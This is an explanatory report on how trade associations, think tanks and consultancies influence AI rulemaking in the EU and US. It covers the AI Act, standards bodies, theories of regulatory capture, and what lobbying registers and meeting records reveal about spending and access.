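# Consultancies, trade associations and think tanks as intermediaries in AI rulemaking

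## Who the intermediaries are and where AI rules are made

Intermediaries in policymaking are organisations that carry, reshape or vouch for the positions of others. In artificial intelligence (AI) rulemaking, the main ones are trade associations, think tanks and consultancies. A company that builds AI systems can write to a minister under its own name, as the largest companies do, but it can also pay an association to argue for the whole industry, fund a research institute whose work it likes, or hire a firm that knows which official to call. Campaigners who want tighter rules use some of the same routes.

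These organisations have different opportunities to influence AI rules in the European Union and the United States. The EU has one central law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and places the strictest duties on sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement. American AI rules come piecemeal from Congress, federal agencies and the states.

### The organisations and who pays them

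Companies fund a trade association to speak for them jointly. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital industry in Brussels, warned during the debate on the AI Act that the EU risked falling further behind the United States and China, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, an account of technology lobbying by SOMO, a Dutch campaigning research group. An association answers to its members, but not to all of them equally. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) distinguishes members that only pay dues from those that help choose lobbyists, set priorities or sit on the committee that decides strategy.

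Think tanks publish policy research and advice, and get their money from donors, companies, governments or contracts. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief published by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) asked the EU to make AI developers share safety reports with regulators before releasing a model. They thanked experts from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and from Pour Demain, another policy organisation. Four years earlier, according to SOMO, the Centre held a discussion of EU competition rules in partnership with Apple, with two Apple-funded groups on the panel. Think tanks have no clients in the ordinary sense, but answer to their own boards and, more loosely, to funders, who may not renew their support.

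Consultancies do two easily confused jobs, and one firm can do both. In either job, the firm answers to whoever hired it. Lobbying consultancies contact officials and lawmakers on behalf of paying clients. Policy consultancies study, draft or organise policy work for a fee, often from a government. For example, the European Commission paid outside contractors to help run the drafting of its 2025 Code of Practice for AI models.

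Lobbying registers cover the lobbying a consultancy does for clients, but not the work it is hired to do for government. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, a consultancy must name every client for whom it lobbies the EU institutions and give a revenue bracket for each, and the register's staff reject entries such as "confidential information". The register does not cover work the same firm does for an EU institution under a procurement contract. In the United States, communications that a federal contract requires are similarly not lobbying contacts, although a contractor that tries to sway policy or win a new contract loses that exemption.

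EU law also defines "intermediary" more narrowly than lobbying researchers usually do. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which set up the EU's current Transparency Register, defines an intermediary as someone who advances a client's interests, so the term fits lobbying consultancies and law firms. Trade associations register as representing their members, and think tanks normally register as non-commercial.

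### The ordinary case and the ordinary worry

In that same agreement, the official argument for hearing from outsiders is that they give the institutions "channels for external views and expertise". This argument has some force for AI, since the regulated firms are often best placed to produce the technical knowledge that regulators need, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Intermediaries also save officials time. An association that has already settled its members' differences submits one paper where officials might otherwise have received dozens, which is useful to an EU AI Office that Torchio and Goodgeri consider understaffed.

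Small firms perhaps have the strongest case for using an intermediary, because few can afford staff in Brussels. An association called Small Business Standards represents them in the committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act. It leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards, and EU grants fund part of its work.

Officials cannot easily tell who is behind a group that speaks for small business. During negotiations on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament voting recommendations that listed small firms as signatories. When journalists rang the firms, most did not remember signing. According to SOMO, a lobbying firm ran the council and Google funded its EU work. The council replied that its website disclosed the partnership. Resources are also unequal.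 By SOMO's count, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025.

Funding can matter without changing anyone's mind. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank with technology companies among its supporters, told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without their money. That may well be true, since a funder that can choose among think tanks has little reason to pressure any of them. It can pay for more of the work it already agrees with.

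### Where EU rules open to outsiders

The European Commission drafts EU laws, which are probably easiest to influence before a draft exists. Before drafting the AI Act, the Commission set up an expert group in 2018 to advise on ethical guidelines. SOMO reports that 37 of its 56 members represented the technology industry, and blames this for the Commission's later choice to regulate AI as a product, with technical standards filling in the detail. The complaint about the group's composition is fair, but the causal claim is weaker, because the EU has regulated products this way since 1985 and might have chosen the same method with a quite different group.

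Once the Commission has published a proposal, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each amend it and then negotiate a joint text. Lobbyists who fail in Brussels can try again in a national capital. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, France, Germany and Italy opposed strict binding rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and favoured codes of conduct. The Act imposes binding duties on the providers of these models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", and a code is one way of meeting them. SOMO therefore overstates the three governments' success when it writes that their version prevailed.

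Technical standards are the next opening. A harmonised standard is a specification that the European Commission requests from a European standards body. If a company follows one, authorities must presume that it complies with the matching part of the law unless they can show otherwise, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. The Commission has requested AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a committee set up in 2021 by two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts them. Experts join through their national standards organisations, and Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that this product-safety system must now protect fundamental rights as well.

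Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate this work and that nobody can see whom the experts represent. The Commission replied that industry expertise is central to the work and that, according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

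Codes of practice are looser instruments than standards. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary text that helps model providers comply with the AI Act, but following it does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a standard does. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the code, and the final version was published on 10 July 2025 after three drafts. Torchio and Goodgeri note that no EU legislation governs how the Commission develops such codes, which leaves much to its discretion. The final version omits the third draft's protection for whistleblowers but keeps a requirement for outside evaluation of the riskiest models.

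Legislators can also reopen a law after passing it. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, and the result was the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems and adds a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

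One reason the lawmakers gave for amending the law was that a committee of outside experts was late in delivering the technical standards meant to support it.

### Where American rules open to outsiders

In Congress, intermediaries mainly try to influence the members and staff who write and vote on bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, an AI rule made by Congress, criminalises publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

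Federal agencies turn broad statutes into detailed rules through notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. The Department of Health and Human Services used this procedure for a rule, finalised in late 2023, that required developers of certified health-record software to disclose information about the design and testing of the predictive tools they supply. Tran and colleagues found 40 AI-related files across 10 federal agencies that drew public comments and ended in a government response. Many such files are requests for information that lead to guidance or reports rather than binding rules.

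State legislatures are the remaining route, and an important one for proposals aimed mainly at preventing severe harm from advanced AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed into law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Federal lobbying reports do not cover contacts with state lawmakers, so anyone tracing who lobbied on the California law has to start with the state's own records.

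### Access, influence and capture

Access is the chance to put a position to decision-makers, in a meeting, on a committee or at an invited workshop. Influence is the difference between the rule a government adopts and the rule it would have adopted if the actor had stayed away. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting tilt of its regulation towards its own interests and away from the public interest. An association that meets a commissioner has access. If the meeting changes a clause in a rule, the association also has influence. Capture would take many such changes, over years and at the public's expense.

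Access is easier to observe than influence because it leaves records. When registered lobbyists meet commissioners, their private offices or directors-general, the Commission publishes the meeting within 14 days. Measuring influence requires comparing the actual outcome with what would have happened without the intermediary, which no one can observe. Theories of influence differ over how to reconstruct it.

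The 2026 amendment to the AI Act illustrates the difficulty. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. The amended version requires only measures that support such understanding, and lawmakers justified the change by "experience shared by stakeholders". The official text thus links outside views to a weaker duty, but it does not identify the stakeholders, and lawmakers may have wanted a lighter rule anyway.

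Official acknowledgement can also mislead. Love, whose study Tran and colleagues summarise, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues also cite, warns that a rule that matches one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. If a group talks officials out of an idea before anybody drafts it, the group may have had a great deal of influence, but there is no text to compare, a problem that better data would not solve.

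Researchers therefore piece influence together from records that mostly serve other purposes.

| Record | Who creates it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Transparency Register | Lobbying organisations; the register's staff check entries | Clients, spending or revenue, laws targeted, senior Commission meetings | Contract work for EU institutions; answers to officials' direct requests for expertise; unplanned meetings |
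| US federal lobbying reports | Lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists | Clients, issues, quarterly income or spending | Clients who pay a firm $3,500 or less a quarter; people who lobby for under 20% of their time for a client; contacts with most career officials; state lobbying |
| Funding and membership disclosures | Think tanks and associations | Members, larger funders, total budget | In the EU register, any funder who gives €10,000 or less, or no more than 10% of the budget; what the funder hoped for |
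| Consultation submissions | Anyone who responds; governments usually publish them | Stated positions and the evidence offered | Who drafted or paid for the text; private conversations; whether officials acted on it |
| Contracts and committee rosters | Government buyers and standards bodies | Who was hired or held a seat | Other clients of the firm; for JTC 21, any affiliation beyond the national body that appointed the expert |
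| Commissioned studies | Consultancies and think tanks | Estimates, methods and often the sponsor | The sponsor's instructions; studies that the sponsor never released |
| Drafts, model bills and final laws | Lawmakers, officials and advocacy groups | Which words changed, and when | Why they changed; ideas dropped before drafting |
| Interviews and press reports | Researchers, journalists and their sources | Informal contacts, motives, the mood of a negotiation | Whatever sources hide, forget or never saw |

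## Why interests work through intermediaries, and what would count as influence

### Sharing the cost of lobbying

Companies in the same industry often want the same thing from government, and each would rather the others paid to get it. Mancur Olson, an American economist, developed a general theory of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign succeeds, every firm benefits, including those that gave nothing, so a self-interested firm waits for others to act. Olson allowed exceptions for very small groups and for groups with "coercion or some other special device" to make members contribute. His argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to Ostrom, who studied how people cooperate.

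Suppose a proposed AI rule would cost an industry €50 million, and a €2 million campaign would certainly stop it. If the rule's cost falls equally on five firms, each would lose €10 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign alone. If it falls equally on 500 firms, each would lose €100,000, so none would gain by doing that. The people the rule protects are usually in a worse position than the 500 firms, because there may be millions of them, each with little at stake.

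A trade association can get round the free-rider problem by selling training or legal advice to members only and spending part of the income on lobbying. The lobbying is then a by-product of a service that firms would buy anyway. If Olson is right, industries with a few large firms should organise easily, while broad groups such as AI users should organise badly unless someone gives them a separate reason to join.

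According to the economics publication ProMarket (2021), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Political parties need votes and money, which an industry can supply, while each voter loses too little from a rule favouring the industry to find out about it. Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to keep new competitors out. Cash subsidies are less attractive because they would draw in newcomers to share them.

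Stigler tested part of this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also tested when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, but admitted that those results were not robust.

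The theory suggests that large AI developers will favour licences or expensive testing duties that smaller rivals cannot afford. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to existing general law. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn against concluding so quickly that capture justifies deregulation. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. They also describe "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced.

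Both patterns are plausible for AI, which makes the theory hard to test. If a new licensing scheme and the defeat of one both count as industry victories, no outcome could count against the theory. A researcher has to establish what the companies wanted before looking at the outcome.

### Why associations settle on the least their members can accept

Members of an association compete with one another and often disagree about regulation. Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms find it easier to unite behind less regulation, which lowers costs for all of them, than behind new barriers to entry, which help some firms and hurt others.

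An association's members might include an AI developer, a bank that uses the developer's models, and a start-up. The developer might want the bank to carry the legal duty to test AI systems, while the bank wants the developer to carry it and the start-up wants an exemption for small firms. If none of them objects to a later deadline, and each can block a position it dislikes, the association will ask for the later deadline and avoid the question of who should do the testing.

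An association's paper can therefore be a poor guide to what its members would accept. All three firms might accept mandatory testing under some division of the work, but an official who reads only the joint submission would think the whole industry wanted delay. This probably disadvantages safety-focused proposals, since one determined opponent can keep an association from supporting a rule that most members would tolerate.

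Not every association works by unanimity. Where a few large members pay most of the budget and sit on the committee that sets strategy, the joint position may be theirs, and members who dislike it can stay quiet or leave. If members also file their own submissions, comparing these with the association's helps to tell the two cases apart.

Large companies also have a reason to lobby alongside small ones. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest received 3.8%. This could explain why Google funded the Connected Commerce Council, which presented itself as a voice of small business in Brussels.

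### Why a company might let someone else make the argument

A company that opposes a safety rule in its own name may anger customers, employees or officials whose support it needs on other matters. The risk is greater if it has publicly promised to develop AI carefully. A trade association spreads the blame across its members, and any member can say that it did not agree with everything the association said.

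A think tank offers credibility as well as distance. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites Jeffrey Berry's research on American public interest groups, whose reports were more likely to get favourable press coverage than information from companies or trade associations. Even companies with good arguments therefore have a reason to use think tanks, because listeners may dismiss a true claim when it comes from a firm that would profit from it. The company gives up some control, since a think tank with a reputation to protect may publish conclusions that its funder dislikes.

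When several intermediaries make the same argument, legislators may see a consensus where there is only one sponsor. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a testing requirement would drive AI start-ups abroad, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that an endorsement from an informed organisation doubles those odds, as it should if such organisations endorse true claims twice as often as false ones.

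| What the legislator learns | Calculation | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 : 7 | 3 : 7 | 3/10 = 30% |
| One endorsement | 3 × 2 : 7 | 6 : 7 | 6/13 ≈ 46% |
| Two independent endorsements | 3 × 2 × 2 : 7 | 12 : 7 | 12/19 ≈ 63% |
| Three independent endorsements | 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 : 7 | 24 : 7 | 24/31 ≈ 77% |
| Three endorsements that repeat one sponsor's view | 3 × 2 : 7 | 6 : 7 | 6/13 ≈ 46% |

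The three repeated endorsements are only one piece of evidence, so the legislator should double the odds once. A legislator who treats them as independent opinions will be 31 percentage points too confident, even if none of the three organisations has written anything false. If the sponsor would have backed the claim whether or not it was true, the endorsements are not evidence for it, and the chance should stay at 30%.

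Disclosure lets the legislator see which row of the table applies. Without it she has to guess, which also hurts independent organisations. Suppose that organisations endorse true claims 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time, and that she thinks there is a 50% chance that they share a sponsor. The probability of three endorsements is then 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.656 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.232 if it is false. The ratio is about 2.8, which raises the probability that the claim is true to only 55%. Because others might be hiding a sponsor, three honest, independent endorsers leave her estimate 22 percentage points lower than it would be if she knew they were independent.

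Disclosure is less helpful when a sponsor pays organisations that already agree with it, as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's account of its own funding would imply. Suppose there are 30 think tanks, each reaching its own view at the same 80% and 40% rates, and a company funds three that support the claim. All three are sincere, but the company could almost certainly have found three supporters among the 30 even if the claim were false, so their agreement gives a legislator almost no evidence that it is true. She would also need to know how many of the other 27 disagreed, which no funding disclosure includes.

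### Helping allies

Much lobbying does not seem aimed at changing anyone's mind. Hall and Deardorff start from the long-standing observation that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. This is odd if lobbying works by persuasion or by buying votes, since undecided legislators would be better targets for both. The sums can also be puzzlingly small. In one study they discuss, farm groups apparently bought votes on a 1985 farm bill with extra contributions of only $180.

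One explanation is that legislators lack time and staff more than opinions. A lobbyist specialises in a few issues and can provide a sympathetic legislator with policy analysis, information about other members' plans, and help with tasks such as drafting speeches. This lets the legislator do more for a cause she already supports.

The effect of a lobbyist's help depends on the form it takes. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a month and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist hands over a finished speech that would have taken staff 10 hours to write. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours and, if its priorities stay the same, gives 22 to AI and 88 to everything else, so 8 of the 10 hours saved go to other issues. Hall and Deardorff think that lobbying usually resembles a matching grant instead. If the lobbyist works one hour on an AI amendment for every hour that the staff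 put in, each staff hour produces two hours of AI work. The office might then move 10 more of its own hours to AI, which with the lobbyist's 30 makes 60 hours of work, and leave 70 for other issues.

"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, ignore opponents and seldom approach uncommitted legislators, and that the allies will work harder as a result. It also predicts that legislators will welcome like-minded public interest groups that have no money or votes to offer, which suggests that campaigners for safety-focused proposals can gain access by being useful. On this theory, a meeting between a lobbyist and a reliable ally, which looks harmless in a register, may be where influence occurs, because the ally would have voted the same way anyway but might not have produced an amendment without the lobbyist's help.

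Foster (2021) argues in *Testing theories of lobbying* that whether firms lobby allies or opponents is ambiguous evidence of how lobbying works. Hall and Deardorff accept that some lobbying aims to change preferences. They also assume that legislators can tell what a group wants, because most groups have made their positions public. Hidden sponsorship weakens that assumption, since a legislator may accept free work from a group whose real aim she would not share.

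### Overloading officials

Agency officials often have too much material, unlike a legislator who is short of it. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) uses "information capture" to mean gaining control over a regulator's decisions through excessive information. Her main examples are American pollution and toxic substance rules. An agency must consider the comments it receives, but the law does almost nothing to make participants sort or shorten them, which is the "filter failure" of the title. Well-funded groups can keep sending letters, technical comments and petitions for reconsideration throughout the life of a rule, and can win by exhausting their opponents without convincing them.

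Wagner expects less wealthy groups to drop out as the issues become more numerous and technical, so the agency hears mainly from those who can afford to continue. Public interest groups are especially likely to drop out when a dispute is hard to explain to donors and the press. Many AI rules are technical and hard to explain, and a consultancy or association with permanent staff is well equipped to stay involved longer than a small charity.

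In this theory, unlike in older accounts of capture, officials can succumb to industry pressure even when they are determined to resist it, and the tilt toward industry can arise without anyone planning it. The theory relies on American administrative law, so it may apply less strongly where officials are free to ignore what they receive.

### Narrowing or widening the choice

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke classified experts by how their advice changes the range of options. Tran and colleagues, who apply two of his types to American comments on AI rules, explain that an issue advocate brings evidence that narrows the choice towards a particular policy, while an honest broker brings evidence that widens it. The types are meant for decisions where values conflict and the facts are uncertain. They do not predict who will win, but they suggest comparing the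 options officials were considering before and after they took the advice.

An issue advocate can be open about both the alternatives and their own preference. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reviews several ways to govern the most advanced AI, including central regulation, controls on computing power, ordinary legal liability and international agreements. Ball then argues for his own scheme, in which private bodies authorised by government would certify developers. In return, developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He also names the three policy organisations he belongs to. A trade association's briefing that mentions only a voluntary code and a slower timetable narrows the choice more, and a busy official may not notice what is missing.

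Repeated narrowing could change what officials regard as reasonable. Engstrom (2013) contrasts an older view of capture, in which some interests organise better than others, with "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry gets regulators to think as it does. Interviews about how agendas form are the most direct evidence of this, because ideas that nobody takes seriously are rarely written down.

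### What a claim of influence or capture has to show

Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects, so whoever gained from a rule was probably meant to gain. Carpenter and Moss consider this inference far too easy. Any regulation shifts money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. A rule can also match an industry's wishes for innocent reasons. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter (2013) mentions that officials may be representing the people affected, may have good reasons to consider an industry's circumstances, or may be serving a public interest that happens to coincide with the industry's.

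Calling a rule captured therefore requires evidence of four further things:

- Harm to the public interest, which means first stating what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to dispute.
- A counterfactual, meaning a reasoned account of the rule that the government would have adopted without the industry's efforts.
- Intent, shown by evidence that the industry knowingly pushed for the change. Having a motive or benefiting from the result is not enough.
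- A mechanism, such as political threats, job offers or control of information, that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss illustrate the standard with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it grew older. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have often cited it as evidence of it.

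Their test is strict, and they accept that it may miss real cases, because companies seldom write down an intention to defeat the public interest. It also excludes Wagner's information capture when nobody planned it. If small groups drop out because of excessive paperwork, the public may be just as badly served even if nobody meant to exclude them, and the remedy is to change the procedure.

A claim of influence requires less than a claim of capture. It is enough to show that the rule would have been different without the actor, and how the actor changed it, since an actor can change a rule for the better or by accident. For example, a safety group that persuades lawmakers to add an incident-reporting duty has influenced the rule without capturing anyone.

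The public interest is the hardest part to define. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter proposes measuring an agency's decisions against the aims of the statute it administers. Coglianese's argument in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* implies that people will still see capture differently, because they disagree about definitions, counterfactuals and values. Carpenter's test is also little help when legislators change the statute itself, as the EU did in 2026 when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

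That postponement shows how demanding the test is. Evidence that companies had asked for a delay and received one would show only that the law matched their wishes. To show influence, a researcher would also have to address the lawmakers' explanation that the technical standards were late. If lawmakers would have postponed the duties for that reason anyway, the companies' requests made no difference. Companies could still have influenced the outcome by helping to hold up the standards, but that would need separate evidence.

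## What lobbying registers and meeting records show

Most published figures on spending to influence AI rules come from lobbying registers, where lobbying organisations report their own spending. EU and US rules on who must declare and what to count differ so much that the totals are not comparable.

### What organisations declare in the EU

Registration is legally voluntary, but commissioners and their private offices meet only registered organisations. The European Parliament also requires registration from anyone who wants a long-term entry pass or a speaking slot at a committee hearing. The register's staff can remove an organisation that breaks the code of conduct and bar it for up to two years, but they cannot fine it.

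Under the EU Transparency Register's guidelines, the money an organisation declares depends on whose interests it represents.

| Whose interests | Typical organisations | What they declare | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own or their members' | Companies, trade associations | Yearly cost of lobbying the EU | A range |
| Their clients' | Lobbying consultancies, law firms | Yearly lobbying revenue from each client | A range for each client |
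| Non-commercial | Think tanks, charities, campaign groups | Entire yearly budget, plus the larger funders | An exact sum |

Companies and associations have to count staff, offices, campaigns, events, consultants' fees and the part of their association dues that pays for lobbying as lobbying costs. If an association spends 60% of its time lobbying the EU, a member counts 60% of its dues. Organisations convert lobbying staff into full-time equivalents, so three employees who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week lobbying count as 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75 people.

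The ranges are €100,000 wide for mid-sized budgets and €1 million wide for larger ones, and the top range has no upper limit. Meta's entry therefore shows €10 million or more, and would not change if the company doubled its spending, unless it chose to give more detail.

As the third row of the table shows, non-commercial organisations have been unable to declare a separate lobbying budget since September 2021, which makes it almost impossible to compare campaigners' lobbying spending with that of companies. Cefic, the chemical industry's association, puts its lobbying costs at €12.29 million out of a total budget of €47.3 million. A think tank with the same accounts would declare only the €47.3 million. The register therefore cannot show whether groups that want stricter AI safety rules spend a tenth or a hundredth of what AI companies spend on lobbying.

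The guidelines for the EU's lobbying register set no minimum spend, and even an organisation with one person lobbying for a tenth of their time should register. The €1 million cut-off mentioned in many press reports comes from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which use it to choose the organisations in their yearly ranking of big spenders. The latest edition, *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), covers 173 of the more than 8,250 companies and trade associations in the register. Soler (2025), in *Big tech, banking, energy*, mistakenly wrote that only organisations spending more than €1 million have to disclose their lobbying budgets.

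### What organisations declare in the United States

Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbying firm registers separately for each client above the $3,500 quarterly threshold. An organisation with its own lobbyists registers once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate adjust that figure for inflation every four years. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months (Inside Political Law, *LDA's registration thresholds increase for lobbyist employers and lobbying firms*, 2025).

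The US 20% test can leave a good deal of lobbying unreported. Suppose a company has ten policy staff who each spend 15% of their time lobbying. In Brussels it would declare 1.5 full-time equivalents. In Washington none of the ten would count as a lobbyist, and if the company employed nobody else who qualified, it would not have to register.

Registered organisations report every quarter. The U.S. Code requires them to list the issues they lobbied on, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. Lobbying firms give a good-faith estimate of income from each client, and organisations with their own lobbyists estimate their expenses. Because filers report quarterly and round amounts to the nearest $10,000, American spending figures are more up to date and more precise than European ones. The filings are less detailed about meetings than EU records, which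 list them individually. A U.S. filing that lists the House of Representatives could reflect a call to one member's office or visits to two hundred.

California's Political Reform Act requires organisations that hire a lobbying firm or employ a lobbyist to report their payments every quarter and identify the bills they lobbied on. An organisation with no lobbyist must still report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions, so California's filings cover some campaigns that federal rules would miss. The filings can show who lobbied on SB 53, the bill that became California's frontier AI law, but organisations need not state which side they were on.

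### The European totals

Every two years, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl add up the lobbying spending declared by the whole digital industry. The total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Stieffatre, 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). The 2025 figure covers 733 organisations (TechCentral.ie, 2025). The groups used the lowest value in each declared range, but counted declarations under €10,000 as €5,000 (*Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*). The actual sum of the declarations is therefore probably higher, before any correction for double counting.

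Ten organisations accounted for about a third of the industry's declared spending on lobbying in Brussels. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists nine companies, led by Meta, Microsoft and Apple, and one trade association, DIGITALEUROPE. Together they declared €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier. The industry total rose by €38 million over the same period, so roughly three-quarters of the growth came from smaller spenders, including AI developers that recently opened Brussels offices, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI.

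Lobbying staff grew from 699 to 890 full-time equivalents, and 437 of the lobbyists held passes to the Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The 890 work on every digital file, from consumer law to telecommunications, and also lobby the Commission and national governments, so campaigners' comparison with the Parliament's 720 members is a little unfair. Headcounts are also easy to confuse with full-time equivalents. For example, the 44 people in Meta's Brussels operation mentioned in BSS's *From potato chips to silicon chips* (2026) include part-timers.

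The 2026 league table gives a smaller figure for technology, €73 million, because it counts only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each, while the €151 million also includes hundreds of small ones. The sector still leads finance (€66.75 million), energy (€52 million), and chemicals and agriculture (€46.5 million). Amazon declared at least €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Across all sectors the 173 organisations declared €381.75 million, 7.8% more than the same organisations had a year before. That rate probably slightly overstates the growth in corporate lobbying in general, because the sample excludes organisations that cut their budgets below €1 million during the year and includes those that rose above it.

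The declarations are often wrong. The European Biogas Association declares a lobbying budget of less than €100,000 but also €156,000 in fees to three consultancies. The food company Danone reports paying the consultancy Acumen for lobbying, but Acumen does not list Danone as a client. Campaigners could spot the second discrepancy only because the rules require both sides of a contract to declare it.

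After publishing their first league table (2025), the two groups complained to the register's staff about suspicious entries. The staff found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported, and Nestlé raised its figure by €850,000. The complaint led to corrections worth €47.7 million, of which €2.45 million were increases and the rest were reductions and deleted entries. Almost all the money corrected had therefore been over-reported, although campaigners stress under-reporting. This affects the league table less than the figures suggest, because the groups remove implausible entries before adding up the totals. In 2026 they removed 16 of 189 entries, and none of the 16 had a Brussels office or a Parliament pass.

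### Counting the same euro twice

Company, association and consultancy totals overlap. Suppose a company declares €5.0 million, including €1.0 million in consultancy fees and €0.5 million in association dues. The consultancy declares the same €1.0 million as revenue, and the association spends the €0.5 million on lobbying and declares that too.

| Who declares | What the money paid for | Amount |
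|---|---|---|
| Company | Own lobbying (€3.5m), consultancy (€1.0m), association dues (€0.5m) | €5.0m |
| Consultancy | Lobbying for the company | €1.0m |
| Association | Lobbying funded by the company's dues | €0.5m |
| Sum of the three declarations | | €6.5m |
| Actual activity | | €5.0m |

Adding the three entries together overstates the activity by 30%, even though all three organisations filled in the form correctly. The EU institutions deliberately allow this because they prefer counting an expense twice to missing it.

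The league table leaves out consultancies and law firms to avoid the problem, but includes both companies and associations. In the example, that would give €5.5 million, which is closer but still too high. DIGITALEUROPE and some of its largest members, including Amazon, appear in the same rankings, so part of their dues is probably counted twice. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because members do not have to publish what they pay each association. Leaving out associations too would make the total too low, because it would miss lobbying paid for by members that have no register entry of their own.

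The example is more useful for splitting the company's money into layers, which shows that 30% of it went through intermediaries. Transparency International EU attempted something similar in an older study of the five biggest technology companies. It found that 26 consultancies and law firms were receiving between €3 million and nearly €8 million a year from them, and that the five declared memberships of 66 associations and think tanks. The fee estimate is probably so wide because clients' fees appear only as ranges. The membership count doesn't show whether a company pays an association €5,000 a year or €500,000.

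### Meetings

In the first half of 2025, the technology companies held 146 recorded meetings with senior Commission officials and 232 with members of the European Parliament. That is about three per working day, the figure campaigners quote. AI was the subject the companies raised most, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), and the Code of Practice was often on the agenda.

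Meeting records also make it easier to separate companies from associations than spending totals do. The news service Table.media, whose count the 2026 league table cites, found that commissioners' private offices held more meetings with companies in 2025 than in any year since records began in 2014. Companies accounted for 40% of the offices' meetings, business associations for 29% and non-governmental organisations for 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. About two in five of the business meetings were with an association. These figures cover all policy areas, and the non-governmental organisations include environmental and consumer groups, so the fall in their share is at most weak evidence of a decline for groups that work on AI safety.

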